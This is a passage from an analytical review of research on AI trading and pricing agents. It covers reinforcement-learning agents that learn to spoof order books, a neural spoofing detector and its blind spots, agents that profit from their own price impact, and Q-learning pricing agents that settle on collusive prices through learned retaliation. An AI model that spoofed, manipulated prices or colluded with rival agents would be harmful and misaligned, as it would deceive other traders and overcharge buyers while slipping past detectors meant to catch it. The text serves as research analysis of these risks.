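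As a control, Byrd trained a restricted agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It made $405 a day, so an agent could learn to trade profitably in this market without spoofing. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cancelling bids, though, because the restricted agent could not place waiting bids. A better control would let the agent place bids but make it leave them in the book long enough for others to accept.

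This is the best example here of the middle degree of discovery, since each action has an honest use and the agent had to learn the order in which to combine them. Byrd's design did make spoofing easier to learn. The agent did not choose the size of its bids, and one of its actions renewed a bid near the current price, which is just what a spoofer needs. Byrd also knew from the hand-written rule that these actions were enough for profitable spoofing. But the reward did not refer to spoofing. Byrd cites official guidance that excludes reckless conduct from the American definition of spoofing, so a firm that built such an agent without meaning it to spoof might not be breaking that rule.

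### The detector

Large profits at the expense of traders who read the order book suggest spoofing but do not prove it. Byrd therefore built a detector, a neural network that takes a trader's last twenty order placements and cancellations and returns a score between 0 and 1. The data from the runs with the hand-written spoofer contained 2,611,707 sequences of twenty actions, of which 84,666 (about 3.2 per cent) came from the spoofer while it was spoofing.

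Byrd tried four pieces of information about each action: whether it was a placement or a cancellation, whether it concerned buying or selling, the price and the quantity. The first two together worked best, and price was useless by itself. Byrd then compared six kinds of network on a fifth of the data that had played no part in training, or about 522,000 sequences, 16,900 of them spoofing:

| Network | Honest sequences flagged | Spoofing sequences missed |
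|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 125 | 6 |
| LSTM | 97 | 4 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 88 | 4 |
| GRU | 69 | 0 |
| Convolutional | 36 | 1 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 32 | 0 |

The LSTM and GRU networks process the actions in order, and their bidirectional versions also process them in reverse. The convolutional network, which Byrd chose for the later experiments, detects short patterns in the sequence. Even the simple feed-forward network made few mistakes, so the task was evidently easy.

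The detector gave the honest rule an average score of 0.000 and the spoofing rule 0.842. The unrestricted learning agent averaged 0.755 across all bid sizes, and the restricted agent scored practically zero. Byrd concluded from the scores and profits that the unrestricted agent had learned to spoof.

### Training the agent not to spoof

Byrd then used the detector during training to discourage spoofing, in two ways. One was to scale the reward. When the agent sold its shares at a profit r, it received only

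r′ = r × (1 − D)

where D is the detector's score for its last twenty actions. A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 would earn a reward of 100. The agent still keeps the money, but it learns as if the trade had been worth much less.

The other remedy was to re-rank the actions before the agent chose one. Byrd's agent normally picks an action at random, with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's stored value. With re-ranking, the detector first scores what the recent history would look like if the agent took that action. The probability is then proportional to

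e^(Q × (1 − D))

Suppose an agent can either place a bid, which has a value of 3, or do nothing, which has a value of 1. It would normally place the bid 88 per cent of the time. If the bid would bring the score to 0.9 and doing nothing would leave it at 0, the bid's effective value falls to 0.3 and the agent places it only 33 per cent of the time.

Re-ranking discourages a suspicious action while the agent is choosing what to do, whereas a scaled reward comes only when the agent sells, so the agent has to learn which earlier actions reduced it. But re-ranking multiplies the value of a suspicious action by a small number, which brings a negative value closer to zero. A suspicious action that the agent expects to lose money therefore becomes *more* likely. Byrd avoided this problem in the scaled reward by scaling only profits.

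These are the average results per simulated day, in dollars. The last column leaves out the fastest reader:

| Trader | Detector score | Its profit | Profit per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Restricted agent | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Spoofing rule | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Unrestricted agent | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Agent with re-ranked actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
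| Agent with scaled rewards | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

By these figures, re-ranking reduced the agent's profit by 65 per cent and scaling reduced it by 68 per cent. However, the profit shown for the unrestricted agent is for 2,500-share bids only. Compared with its average over all six bid sizes, about $87,000, the remedies reduced profit by about three-quarters. They also benefited the owner by eliminating the agent's rare but very large losses. Byrd suspects that these losses occurred when somebody accepted a false bid.

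Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof, but the last column casts doubt on this. Each reader lost nearly 50 times as much beside the guided agents as beside the restricted agent, and more than half as much as beside the rule written to spoof. The guided agents also earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule that had the same set of actions.

The agents may have found a profitable way to use waiting bids that misled nobody, or they may have continued to spoof in ways that hardly affected the average score. An average of 0.043 could mean that every sequence looked almost innocent, or that about 4 per cent of them looked like outright spoofing. Rerunning the market with the agent's waiting bids hidden from the traders that read the order book could show which happened. If most of the profit disappeared, it must have depended on what those traders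 saw.

### What the detector can miss

The detector learned to recognise spoofing from one hand-written spoofer. Byrd varied the size of the spoofer's false orders and their distance from the best price, but not its plan. The test sequences came from the same simulations as the training sequences, so the near-perfect results show that the network can recognise this spoofer again. The score of 0.842 for the spoofing rule is slightly stronger evidence, although Byrd also wrote that rule and it follows much the same plan. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

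The detector may also have learned a shortcut. A network given only whether each action was a placement or a cancellation, without price, quantity or direction, did almost as well as the final version. This suggests that few honest traders in the simulation placed and cancelled orders in a similar pattern. On Nasdaq, by contrast, traders cancelled 95 per cent of limit orders, half of them within a second, according to a study cited by Wang and colleagues. Market makers constantly place and cancel orders for legitimate reasons, so the detector might misclassify many of them as spoofers.

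False alarms matter more when spoofing is rare. Byrd's convolutional network flagged 36 of about 505,000 honest test sequences, or 0.007 per cent. Spoofing made up 3.2 per cent of the test set, so 99.8 per cent of the network's alarms were correct. If an exchange used the network to screen a million sequences, of which only 100 were spoofing, it would flag about 71 honest ones. Even if it also caught all 100 spoofing sequences, about two in five of its alarms would be false. If honest traders unlike those it was trained on raised the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, there would be about 10,000 false alarms, and an investigator would have to check about 100 alarms to find one case of spoofing.

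### Detection in real order books

Wang and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a reliable detector on labelled examples from real markets, because nobody has a suitable collection of confirmed cases. Researchers with special access have made some progress. Byrd's survey describes one group that used private data from a Brazilian brokerage, where each trader had an anonymous but consistent identifier, and flagged likely spoofing with a decision tree designed by experts. Another group used cases publicised by Chinese regulators to identify the days when spoofing occurred. A network that saw only completed trades could detect a "pump and dump", in which manipulators talk up a share and then sell it, but it could not detect spoofing, which is unsurprising because false orders do not usually lead to trades.

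*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to detect spoofing based on the spoofer's incentives. A neural network predicts how the price is likely to move after an order of a given size at a given distance from the best price. The researchers then calculate how a trader could reduce its expected costs by adding a large false order, and use this to derive a rule for flagging suspicious orders. They found that an order's effect fades quickly with distance, but that orders placed deep in the book could still move the price significantly for a short time. The rule takes less than 100 microseconds per order, fast enough to run while the market is trading. Among the flagged orders, the researchers found patterns of layering, in which a trader stacks false orders at several prices.

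*Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar examples similar numerical descriptions and different examples distinct ones. Manipulators can adapt to any of these detectors, though doing so probably makes their manipulation less effective.

A rule that flags orders a spoofer would benefit from does not have to be trained on past spoofers, which avoids the main weakness of Byrd's detector. But an honest investor who wants to buy 200 shares may place the same bid. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know whether the same trader was selling at the time and how quickly it cancelled the bid afterwards.

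## A trader that profits from its own effect on the price

A trader can also move a price with genuine trades alone and take its profit in the same market. It buys shares, which raises the price, and then sells them at the higher price. Selling pushes the price back down, so the scheme is profitable only if the purchases raise the price by more than the sales lower it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether a learning agent would find such a scheme in a simulated market that allowed it.

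### Why buying slowly and selling quickly can pay

A trade's impact on the price has two parts. Permanent impact changes the price for everyone who trades afterwards. Temporary impact is the extra amount a trader pays for trading quickly, and it disappears before the next trade.

Suppose all price impact is permanent and linear, with each share traded moving the price by 1. A trader buys four shares one at a time, and the price rises from 100 to 104. If each trade takes place halfway between the price before it and the price after it, the shares cost 408 in total. Selling all four at once takes the price back to 100, so the trader receives an average of 102 per share, or 408 in total, and breaks even.

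Now suppose the impact is concave, meaning a larger trade moves the price further, but by less per share. If impact follows the square root of the trade's size, one share still moves the price by 1, but four shares sold together move it by only 2. The purchases cost 408 as before. The sale takes the price from 104 to 102 and brings in 412, so the trader makes 4 and ends with no shares.

In economics, a round trip is a series of trades that leaves the trader's position unchanged, and a dynamic arbitrage is a round trip with a positive expected profit. Huberman and Stanzl define price manipulation the same way in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*. They proved that when a trade's impact does not vary over time, only linear permanent impact rules out manipulation by someone who can trade often enough. Temporary impact need not be linear.

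### The price equations

In the model that Tsaknaki and colleagues used, the trader has 21 steps. It buys v shares at each step, with a negative v for a sale, and may trade fractions of a share. The equations are:

S(t) = S(t−1) + f(v(t)) + σ × noise

price paid at step t = S(t−1) + κ × v(t)

f(v) = θ × v^δ for a purchase, and −θ × |v|^δ for a sale

S is the market price, f is the permanent impact and σ (volatility) sets the size of the random price changes. The researchers set θ at 0.0001, the temporary impact κ at 0.0003 and the exponent δ at 0.1. Permanent impact would be linear if δ were 1, but at 0.1 it is extremely concave, so doubling a trade increases its permanent effect on the price by only 7 per cent.

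The random changes average zero, so for a round trip they drop out of the expected profit:

expected profit = −Σ f(v(t)) × [v(t+1) + … + v(21)] − κ × Σ v(t)²

The first sum multiplies each trade's effect on the price by all later trades. A purchase adds to the profit if the trader later sells more than it buys. The second sum is the cost of temporary impact.

The simplest manipulative plan uses two speeds. The trader buys α shares at each of the first n steps, then sells β = nα / (21 − n) at each remaining step. The two parts of its expected profit are then:

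impact gain = (nα / 2) × [(n + 1) × f(α) − (20 − n) × f(β)]

cost = κ × [nα² + (21 − n)β²]

Here f(β) stands for the size of the price fall from each sale. The most profitable choice is to buy about 0.184 shares a step for 18 steps and sell about 1.10 a step for the last three. Each purchase raises the price by 0.0000844, while each sale, though six times as large, lowers it by only 0.000101. The impact gain is

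(18 × 0.184 / 2) × [19 × 0.0000844 − 2 × 0.000101] ≈ 0.00232

The cost is 0.00127, which leaves an expected profit of about 0.00104. The price ends 0.0012 higher than it began.

With an exponent of 1, the same trades would have an impact gain of only 0.00021 and lose about 0.00106 overall. There is a gain only because, in this model, each trade takes place before its own permanent impact. No other round trip would make an expected profit either, because the expected profit simplifies to (θ/2 − κ) × Σ v(t)², and κ is six times θ/2.

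### The learning agent and its rival

The agent used deep deterministic policy gradient, the same method as the learning benchmark manipulator. It observed only the time step, the price and how many shares it held, and it trained for 500 episodes of 21 steps. At the last step it had to get rid of any shares it still held.

Its rival had the form of the equations but not the values of θ, κ and δ. It estimated them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each carried out at a constant speed, and then computed the most profitable round trip for those estimates. The researchers also tested the two-speed plan and a plan from an optimiser that could choose a different trade at each step. Both plans used the true values.

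These are the average profits over 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths:

| Method | High volatility (0.0168) | Intermediate (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed plan, true values | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Optimised plan, true values | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Plan estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Plan estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |

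At high volatility, no method made a statistically significant profit. The plans based on estimates lost heavily because random price changes obscured the impact the rival was trying to measure. If the rival underestimated the temporary impact, it would trade far too much, and the cost of trading rises with the square of the trade's size.

The high-volatility test had too few runs to measure the profits of the plans with true values. The two-speed plan has an expected profit of 10.4 at every volatility, so its result of 32 was mostly luck. The profit from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.144, nearly 140 times the expected gain, so about 80,000 runs would be needed to distinguish the average clearly from zero.

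The agent did best against its rival, a plan estimated from 5,000 orders, at intermediate volatility. There the agent made a small but significant profit and the rival earned almost nothing. The rival's result differed significantly from zero in only 5 per cent of 100 repetitions, about what chance would produce, although Tsaknaki and colleagues describe its profit as significant. At low volatility, the rival's estimates were accurate enough for it to earn more than twice as much as the agent.

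The high figure was meant to be the realistic one. The researchers took the volatility of Microsoft shares in April 2018 and scaled it to 0.39 of a day, the time an average large order lasts, but they applied the result to each of the order's 21 steps instead of to the whole order. Spread over the steps, it would be about 0.0037 a step, close to the intermediate level.

The agent earned much less than the plans that used the true values. Its profit was statistically significant because it varied little from run to run. The comparison with the rival is also incomplete, because the researchers repeated the estimation 100 times with fresh data but report no such repetition for the agent's profits.

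### Did the agent learn from its effect on the price?

The trained agent bought small amounts for 20 steps and sold everything at the last step. Under the two-speed formula, a plan with a single final sale can earn at most about 0.0005, and the agent earned about that much at low and intermediate volatility. It had evidently found a manipulative strategy, but it is less clear whether it did so because of price impact.

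The reward, as Tsaknaki and colleagues print it, is

reward = S(t) × v(t) − κ × v(t)²

Since v is positive for a purchase, this formula credits the agent with the price of every share it buys and charges it the price of every share it sells, the reverse of what happens to its cash. Without discounting, the credits and charges would nearly cancel over a round trip. But training used a discount factor of 0.99, so a charge at the last step counted for only 82 per cent of an equal credit at the first. This favours buying early and selling at the end, even if the agent's trades do not move the price.

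The researchers trace the direction of the strategy to the reward. When they reversed the sign of the reward's first term, the agent sold first and bought back at the end, which is equally profitable in this market. They do not report retraining the agent with linear impact, which would be a good control. If the retrained agent still bought for 20 steps and sold at the last, it could not have learned the pattern from concave impact.

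### Ending with no shares as a test

Requiring a trader to start and finish with no shares lets a researcher identify where a profit came from. After such a round trip, the profit is all in cash. A trader that finishes with shares may have gained from a general rise in the price, and its profit depends on how those shares are valued. If they are valued at the market price, the trader can inflate its profit with a few last purchases.

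The test also requires that the trader cannot predict price changes it doesn't cause. In this model those changes are random and average zero, so no strategy can profit from them in the long run, and any reliable profit must come from the trader's own impact. A single profitable round trip could be due to chance, so the researchers needed many runs.

In a real market, ending the day with no shares is much weaker evidence that a trader profits from its own effect on the price. Market makers often aim to do this and earn their money from the spread, and some traders do it because they forecast prices well over a few hours. An investigator would also have to estimate what the same trades would have earned if the price had not responded to them.

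The test also doesn't show who was harmed, because the equations contain no other traders, only a price that moves by formula. But the strategy does leave the price higher for reasons unrelated to the company, which defeats part of the market's purpose. The strategy belongs in the middle of the scale of discovery, because the agent had only ordinary purchases and sales available, but Tsaknaki and colleagues had chosen a market in which they had already proved that manipulation is profitable.

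### A pump-and-dump among trend followers

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) also simulated the other traders. The 900 background traders based their orders on the gap between the price and a fixed fundamental value of 10,000, on the recent trend and on random noise. The weight on the trend could reach 100 and the other two only 1, so most of these traders were mainly trend followers.

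Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, instead of reinforcement learning. Each candidate was a fixed list of 800 actions, and each action was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. In each generation, the algorithm ran 10,000 candidates through the simulated market, kept the 400 that earned the most and replaced most of the rest with combinations of those 400. It also changed some actions at random. After 1,500 generations, it had simulated the market 15 million times.

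The winning list began with heavy buying, which raised the price. Trend followers then kept the price rising even though the trader was buying much less, and the trader sold them its shares at a profit. This is a pump-and-dump without the usual false rumours, and no other learning agents helped the trader raise the price.

Mizuta recognised the strategy by comparing when the trader bought and sold with how the price moved. Mizuta then repeated the search with prices fixed at what they would have been without the trader, as in backtesting, a common way for firms to evaluate trading software. In the winning list, the trader now mostly bought shares while they were below their fundamental value, which is ordinary investing. An agent cannot learn to profit from moving prices if its trades never move them, so training on fixed historical prices offers some protection against this kind of manipulation.

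The result shows that manipulation can be the most profitable plan in such a market, but it does not show that a trader could rely on it. Every simulation used the same background traders and random numbers, so the algorithm could fit its list to a single sequence of events. Mizuta ran the full search once and accepts that the search does not show how easily an AI would discover manipulation.

The trader could also finish with shares left over. Mizuta valued each remaining share at 10,000, so the trader could not profit by inflating the price of its own holding, but it could still profit by buying shares below that value and keeping them.

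### Does real price impact allow this?

The trend followers could learn to stop chasing the price. In the experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues, the opportunity lies instead in the price-impact formula, and the obvious objection is that the researchers put it there.

There is strong evidence that real impact is concave. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, lists earlier estimates of the exponent that cluster around 0.5. These estimates describe how far the price moves, on average, when an investor splits a large order into many small trades. The manipulation depends instead on the permanent effect of trading at a given speed.

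In *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005) used 29,509 orders from Citigroup's trading desks to estimate permanent and temporary impact separately. They estimated the permanent exponent at 0.891, with a standard error of 0.10, so they could not reject linear permanent impact (an exponent of 1). Temporary impact was clearly concave, with an exponent of 0.600. The 2026 experiment used their estimation method but assumed concave permanent impact and linear temporary impact.

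If the other parameters stay the same, raising the exponent from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the best two-speed profit from 0.00104 to about 0.00006. At 0.891, the most profitable plan buys less than a millionth of a share at each step.

The model also leaves out the spread. If its price starts at 1, as its volatility figures imply, a spread of 0.03 per cent would wipe out the profit of the two-speed plan. The average spread in the Citigroup data was 0.14 per cent. Schneider and Lillo (2016), in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*, found that trades in one government bond moved the price of another in a way that violated a condition for ruling out arbitrage, but that the spread made simple strategies unprofitable.

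*The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports that all the data known to its authors suggest that impact in real markets also decays, at least over short to medium periods. A trader that buys slowly may therefore lose part of the price rise it caused before it sells.

Impact can be both concave and lasting without allowing manipulation. In Guéant (2013), *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, the effect of each share depends on how many the trader has already bought. The first share might raise the price by 1, and the next three together by another 1, so four shares move it by 2, as the square-root law requires. Selling them at any speed takes the price back down the same path, so the trader gains nothing. Mastromatteo and Bouchaud (2014) also derived square-root impact from an order-book model, which they proved to be free of price manipulation.

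Lee (2026), in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models*, distinguishes more generally between models of fading impact that allow a profitable round trip and those that don't. When there are no other trading costs, some round trip makes money if the model applies the square root to each trade's speed and then lets the effects fade, but none does if the model first adds up the fading effects and then takes the square root of the total. The paper is a recent preprint by an independent researcher who had substantial help from generative AI, so others need to check the proofs.

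The square-root law therefore fits both markets that a trader could manipulate in this way and markets that a trader could not. Data on traders who bought slowly and sold quickly would help to distinguish them, because the price should end higher only in markets that can be manipulated. If a firm trains an agent in a simulator with the wrong impact formula, the agent may learn to profit by manipulating the simulated price and then lose money on the same trades on an exchange.

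## Pricing agents that settle above the competitive price

A shop sets its own price, so it doesn't need false orders or heavy buying to change it. If it raises the price alone, it usually loses customers to its rivals. But if the rivals raise their prices too, all the shops can earn more at the buyers' expense. Antitrust policy mostly targets sellers who explicitly agree to do this, and it might not cover pricing programs that settle on high prices without exchanging messages.

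In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether Q-learning agents would settle on prices above the competitive level. Their simulated market has since become the standard one for this research.

### The market and the agents

Two sellers offer similar products. They choose their prices at the same time in each round, and a formula gives the sales of seller 1:

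sales = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to buyers. If it were smaller, buyers would switch to the cheaper product more readily. The 1 at the end is the option of buying neither. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a seller's profit is (price − 1) × sales.

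If both sellers charge 1.473, each earns 0.223. Neither could earn more by changing its price alone, so 1.473 is the competitive price. If both charge 1.925, the joint-monopoly price, each earns 0.337, the most they can earn together. But either could then cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 0.412 in that round, while the other's profit would drop to 0.201. This raises the question of why two profit-maximising agents would pass up that extra profit.

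The agents chose from fifteen evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. Each agent saw only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 values. Each agent's reward was its own profit. In the main experiment the learning rate was 0.15 and the discount factor 0.95. The chance of choosing a random price in round t was e^(−0.000004t), which is 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and 2 per cent after a million. Training stopped once neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

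### How high the prices went

The researchers measured profit gain on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the joint-monopoly profit. The average gain was 85 per cent in the main experiment, and it stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning and exploration settings.

The collusion index applies the same idea to prices:

collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

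For example, both agents often settled on a price of 1.78, which gives an index of (1.78 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.68. The profit gain at that price, calculated from the demand formula, is 87 per cent. It is higher than the index because profits hardly change near the monopoly price, so sellers can earn most of the extra profit at a lower price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* with 1,024 pairs of agents and a slightly different training procedure, and found an average index of 0.668.

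The two agents settled on the same constant price in 28 per cent of the original sessions and on different constant prices in 37 per cent. In the rest, prices cycled, usually repeating every two rounds.

The high prices belong at the top of the first section's scale of discovery, because an agent trained against a rival with a fixed price would just learn the best response to that price.

### Why the agents stop undercutting each other

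Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices to learned reward and punishment. When they forced one agent to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. On their account, undercutting is unprofitable because a price war follows the brief gain.

Two of their other experiments support this account. Agents with no memory of past prices cannot retaliate, and their profits were only slightly higher than the coarse list of prices alone would produce. Retaliation does little to deter agents with a discount factor of 0.35, and their profit gain was only 16 per cent.

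Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, obtained high prices from agents that had no memory and ignored the future. Their two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to make. Each round, the seller with the lower price sells one unit, as long as that price is at most 10, and equal prices split the sale. Because the sellers choose from only 100 prices, the competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13. Yet in 1,000 runs, the median final price was 8.39 and the lowest was 4.65.

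The agents settle above the competitive price because each one updates only its value for the price it charges. Each agent starts with a random value between 10 and 20 for every price, far above any possible profit. Charging a price lowers its value, so the agent switches to another, until the values have fallen to realistic levels. In one run, both agents then settled on 8.89, where each earned about 3.4 a round. An agent that charged one step less would have earned almost 6.8, but by then each agent's values for all other prices had fallen below 3.4, partly because of rounds in which the rival was cheaper and the agent sold nothing. Neither agent tried those prices again, so their values never recovered.

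Asker and colleagues then let the agents calculate, after each round, what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. All 100 runs settled at 2.13 after roughly 105 rounds. Even just telling the agents that demand falls as price rises lowered prices far more effectively than random experiments did.

This seems to contradict the near-competitive prices of Calvano's memoryless agents. The results probably differ because Calvano's agents explored by trying prices at random for hundreds of thousands of rounds, whereas Asker's relied on inflated starting values to make them try each price. When Calvano and colleagues switched to inflated starting values and no random exploration, their agents colluded almost perfectly.

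Random exploration does not always solve the problem, because two agents' errors can reinforce each other. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this "spontaneous coupling". They studied a game with two actions, which can stand for a high and a low price. Each seller earns 3.6 if both prices are high and 2 if both are low. If only one seller sets the low price, that seller earns 3.8 and the other earns 1.8. The low price therefore earns a seller 0.2 more whatever the rival does.

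Suppose each agent stores one value for each price, counts only immediate profit and has a learning rate of 0.1. Seller A starts with values of 3.60 for the high price and 3.59 for the low one, and seller B with 3.60 and 3.30. Both would charge the high price, but in the first round A happens to try the low one:

| Round | A's price | B's price | A earns | B earns | A's new values (high, low) | B's new values (high, low) |
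|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (random) | High | 3.8 | 1.8 | 3.60, 3.61 | 3.42, 3.30 |
| 2 | Low | High | 3.8 | 1.8 | 3.60, 3.63 | 3.26, 3.30 |
| 3 | Low | Low | 2 | 2 | 3.60, 3.47 | 3.26, 3.17 |
| 4 | High | High | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.60, 3.47 | 3.29, 3.17 |

A tries the low price, earns more, and keeps charging it. B's high price now earns little, so B switches to the low price too. The low price then looks bad to both agents, and they return to the high one. Neither agent has punished the other, since neither can see past prices. A's comparison is flawed because its value for the high price still comes from rounds when B's price was also high, while its value for the low price now includes a round when both prices were low. To choose well, A would have to compare its two prices against the same price from B.

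Frequent enough experiments would correct the error. In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, mutual high prices earn 2g and mutual low prices earn 2, where g is between 1 and 2. A seller earns 2 + g if it alone charges the low price and g if it alone charges the high one. The agents always end up preferring the low price if they choose at random in at least this fraction of rounds:

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

In the example, g is 1.8, so the fraction is two-thirds, which is far more random pricing than a real shop would tolerate. When g is 1.2, the fraction is 18 per cent. Below the threshold, some starting values lead to lasting cycles in which the agents favour the high price at least half the time. The proof covers a smoothed version of the learning process in which both agents start with the same values, but the researchers' simulations of separate agents also produced these cycles.

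Correlated prices can mislead simpler software too. In Calvano's market, a seller that raises its price from the competitive level of 1.473 to 1.6 loses 26 per cent of its sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only 4 per cent if the rival happens to make the same change. A program that ignores the rival would therefore estimate that price barely affects sales, and would charge too much. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports high prices from programs that repeatedly estimate demand and then set the best price for that estimate. Their prices became correlated even though the programs experimented independently.

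According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Abada and Lambin trace high prices to insufficient exploration. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, likewise describes an analysis in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude. In Calvano's experiments, however, profit gains tended to be higher when the agents explored more, possibly because their exploration always faded away. Exploration that ends can leave agents better informed and free to coordinate, while constant exploration keeps correcting their value estimates and disrupts any coordination.

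These explanations can all be partly right. Asker and colleagues also tested agents that remembered the last prices and valued future profits. When these agents evaluated every price, prices settled significantly lower than when the agents learned only from the price they charged, but still above the competitive level. A comparison with memoryless agents suggested that much of the increase had causes other than punishment.

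### What raises or lowers the prices

Calvano and colleagues varied their market in several ways, usually one at a time:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76% |
| Demand varies randomly by a moderate amount | 80% |
| Demand varies randomly by a larger amount | 70% |
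| Buyers see the products as identical | Over 77% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |

Adding sellers makes collusion harder, but it also makes learning harder, because each agent must track more prices. With four sellers, the table of values grows from 3,375 entries to more than 750,000. When three sellers had more time to explore, the profit gain rose from 64 to about 75 per cent.

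The number of sellers had a much larger effect in Asker's market with identical products. Prices ended above the competitive level in every run with two sellers, 71.5 per cent of runs with three, 19.9 per cent with four and 0.1 per cent with ten. A cheaper seller takes the whole of this market, so high prices last only if nobody undercuts them. In a version with differentiated products, prices were still above the competitive level in 60.6 per cent of runs with six sellers.

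Differences in cost between the sellers reduced their profit gain. They would have earned the most together if the lower-cost seller had made more of the sales. Instead, the agents settled on prices that gave the higher-cost seller a disproportionate share of the gain, which reduced their combined profit. Calvano and colleagues suspect that sellers using different learning methods might find it even harder to coordinate.

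In Klein's experiments, Q-learning agents took turns setting prices, and each price stayed fixed while the rival responded. Prices again ended above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues note that this commitment may help sellers coordinate but is a questionable assumption for software that can change a price at any moment.

### Deep learning agents

Q-learning treats the prices 1.47 and 1.51 as unrelated actions, whereas neural networks can generalise from one price to similar ones. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) puts two neural-network agents in Calvano's market. Both use soft actor-critic, a relative of the method that trained the benchmark manipulator. The actor outputs a probability distribution over prices, and training rewards it for keeping some randomness. The agent can therefore explore less when it already has a clearly best price.

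Prices fell at first and then rose, as in Calvano's experiment, but training took 50,000 rounds instead of about a million. The agents also colluded less. Averaged over 100 runs, the profit gain was about 30 per cent with two sellers and 25 per cent with three. Individual two-seller runs ranged from 10 to 60 per cent.

A gain of 30 per cent is weak evidence of coordination by itself. Most of the permitted prices are above the competitive one, so sellers who picked prices at random would gain more (40 per cent in Frick's benchmark). Frick therefore also tested whether an agent could gain by undercutting its rival for one round. In 36 per cent of the tests, undercutting brought no gain.

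Proximal policy optimisation, another deep learning method, reached profit gains above 80 per cent in only about 5,000 rounds. But its agents charged high prices whatever the rival did. A rival could exploit such an agent by undercutting it, so the firm using it would have good reason to replace it, though buyers would pay the high prices until then.

### Is the training too slow or too artificial to matter?

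If sellers change their prices once an hour, a million rounds take 114 years. In many markets, a round cannot be much shorter, because the agent has to wait for customers to respond before it can measure its profit. Few firms would let software set prices largely at random for years while it learned.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise well before training ends, and that firms could train their agents in a simulator first. Simulator training would help less than this suggests, because agents that learned to coordinate with one partner mostly failed to do so with another. When the researchers re-paired trained agents, the profit gain fell to about 20 per cent. When the agents could keep learning, it recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that could still take years if prices were set hourly.

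Faster methods resolve part of the objection. If sellers set one price an hour, Frick's 50,000 rounds would take about six years, and the 5,000 rounds of proximal policy optimisation about seven months. Frick accepts that six years is still long. The tests also assumed constant costs, predictable demand and no new competitors. Real sellers could hardly count on those conditions for that long.

It is also unclear whether firms use software like this. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of over 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. But automated pricing can be as simple as a rule to match the cheapest rival, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread. Asker and colleagues expect sophisticated pricing software to use the knowledge that a higher price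 means fewer sales, as even a simple shopkeeper does, and using it lowered prices in their simulated market.

Firms also choose their pricing software. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that a firm could exploit a rival's Q-learning agent while the agent is still training, so firms might not all choose to use one. Frick replies that using one can still make sense if the firm is patient or the agent learns quickly.

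The results for estimate-then-optimise pricing may therefore matter more than those for Q-learning. Estimating demand and then setting the best price for it is much simpler, and it can keep prices high without learned threats. A firm could adopt this method for ordinary commercial reasons and overcharge its customers without anyone noticing the error, especially if its rivals were making the same one.

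## Testing whether pricing agents punish each other

Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in counting high prices as collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments gives sellers a reason to keep prices up. Buyers overpay with or without such a scheme, but the remedy may differ. If the agents retaliate against anyone who undercuts them, they resemble a cartel, and a regulator might weaken the arrangement by protecting sellers that cut their prices. If the agents merely stopped experimenting too early, there is no threat of retaliation to remove, and a better learning method may solve the problem.

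### Forcing a price cut

Researchers usually look for retaliation with an impulse-response test. They freeze two trained policies, let the prices settle, and then force one agent to cut its price for a single round, usually to the price that would earn it the most in that round. Both agents then follow their own policies again, and the researchers record their prices.

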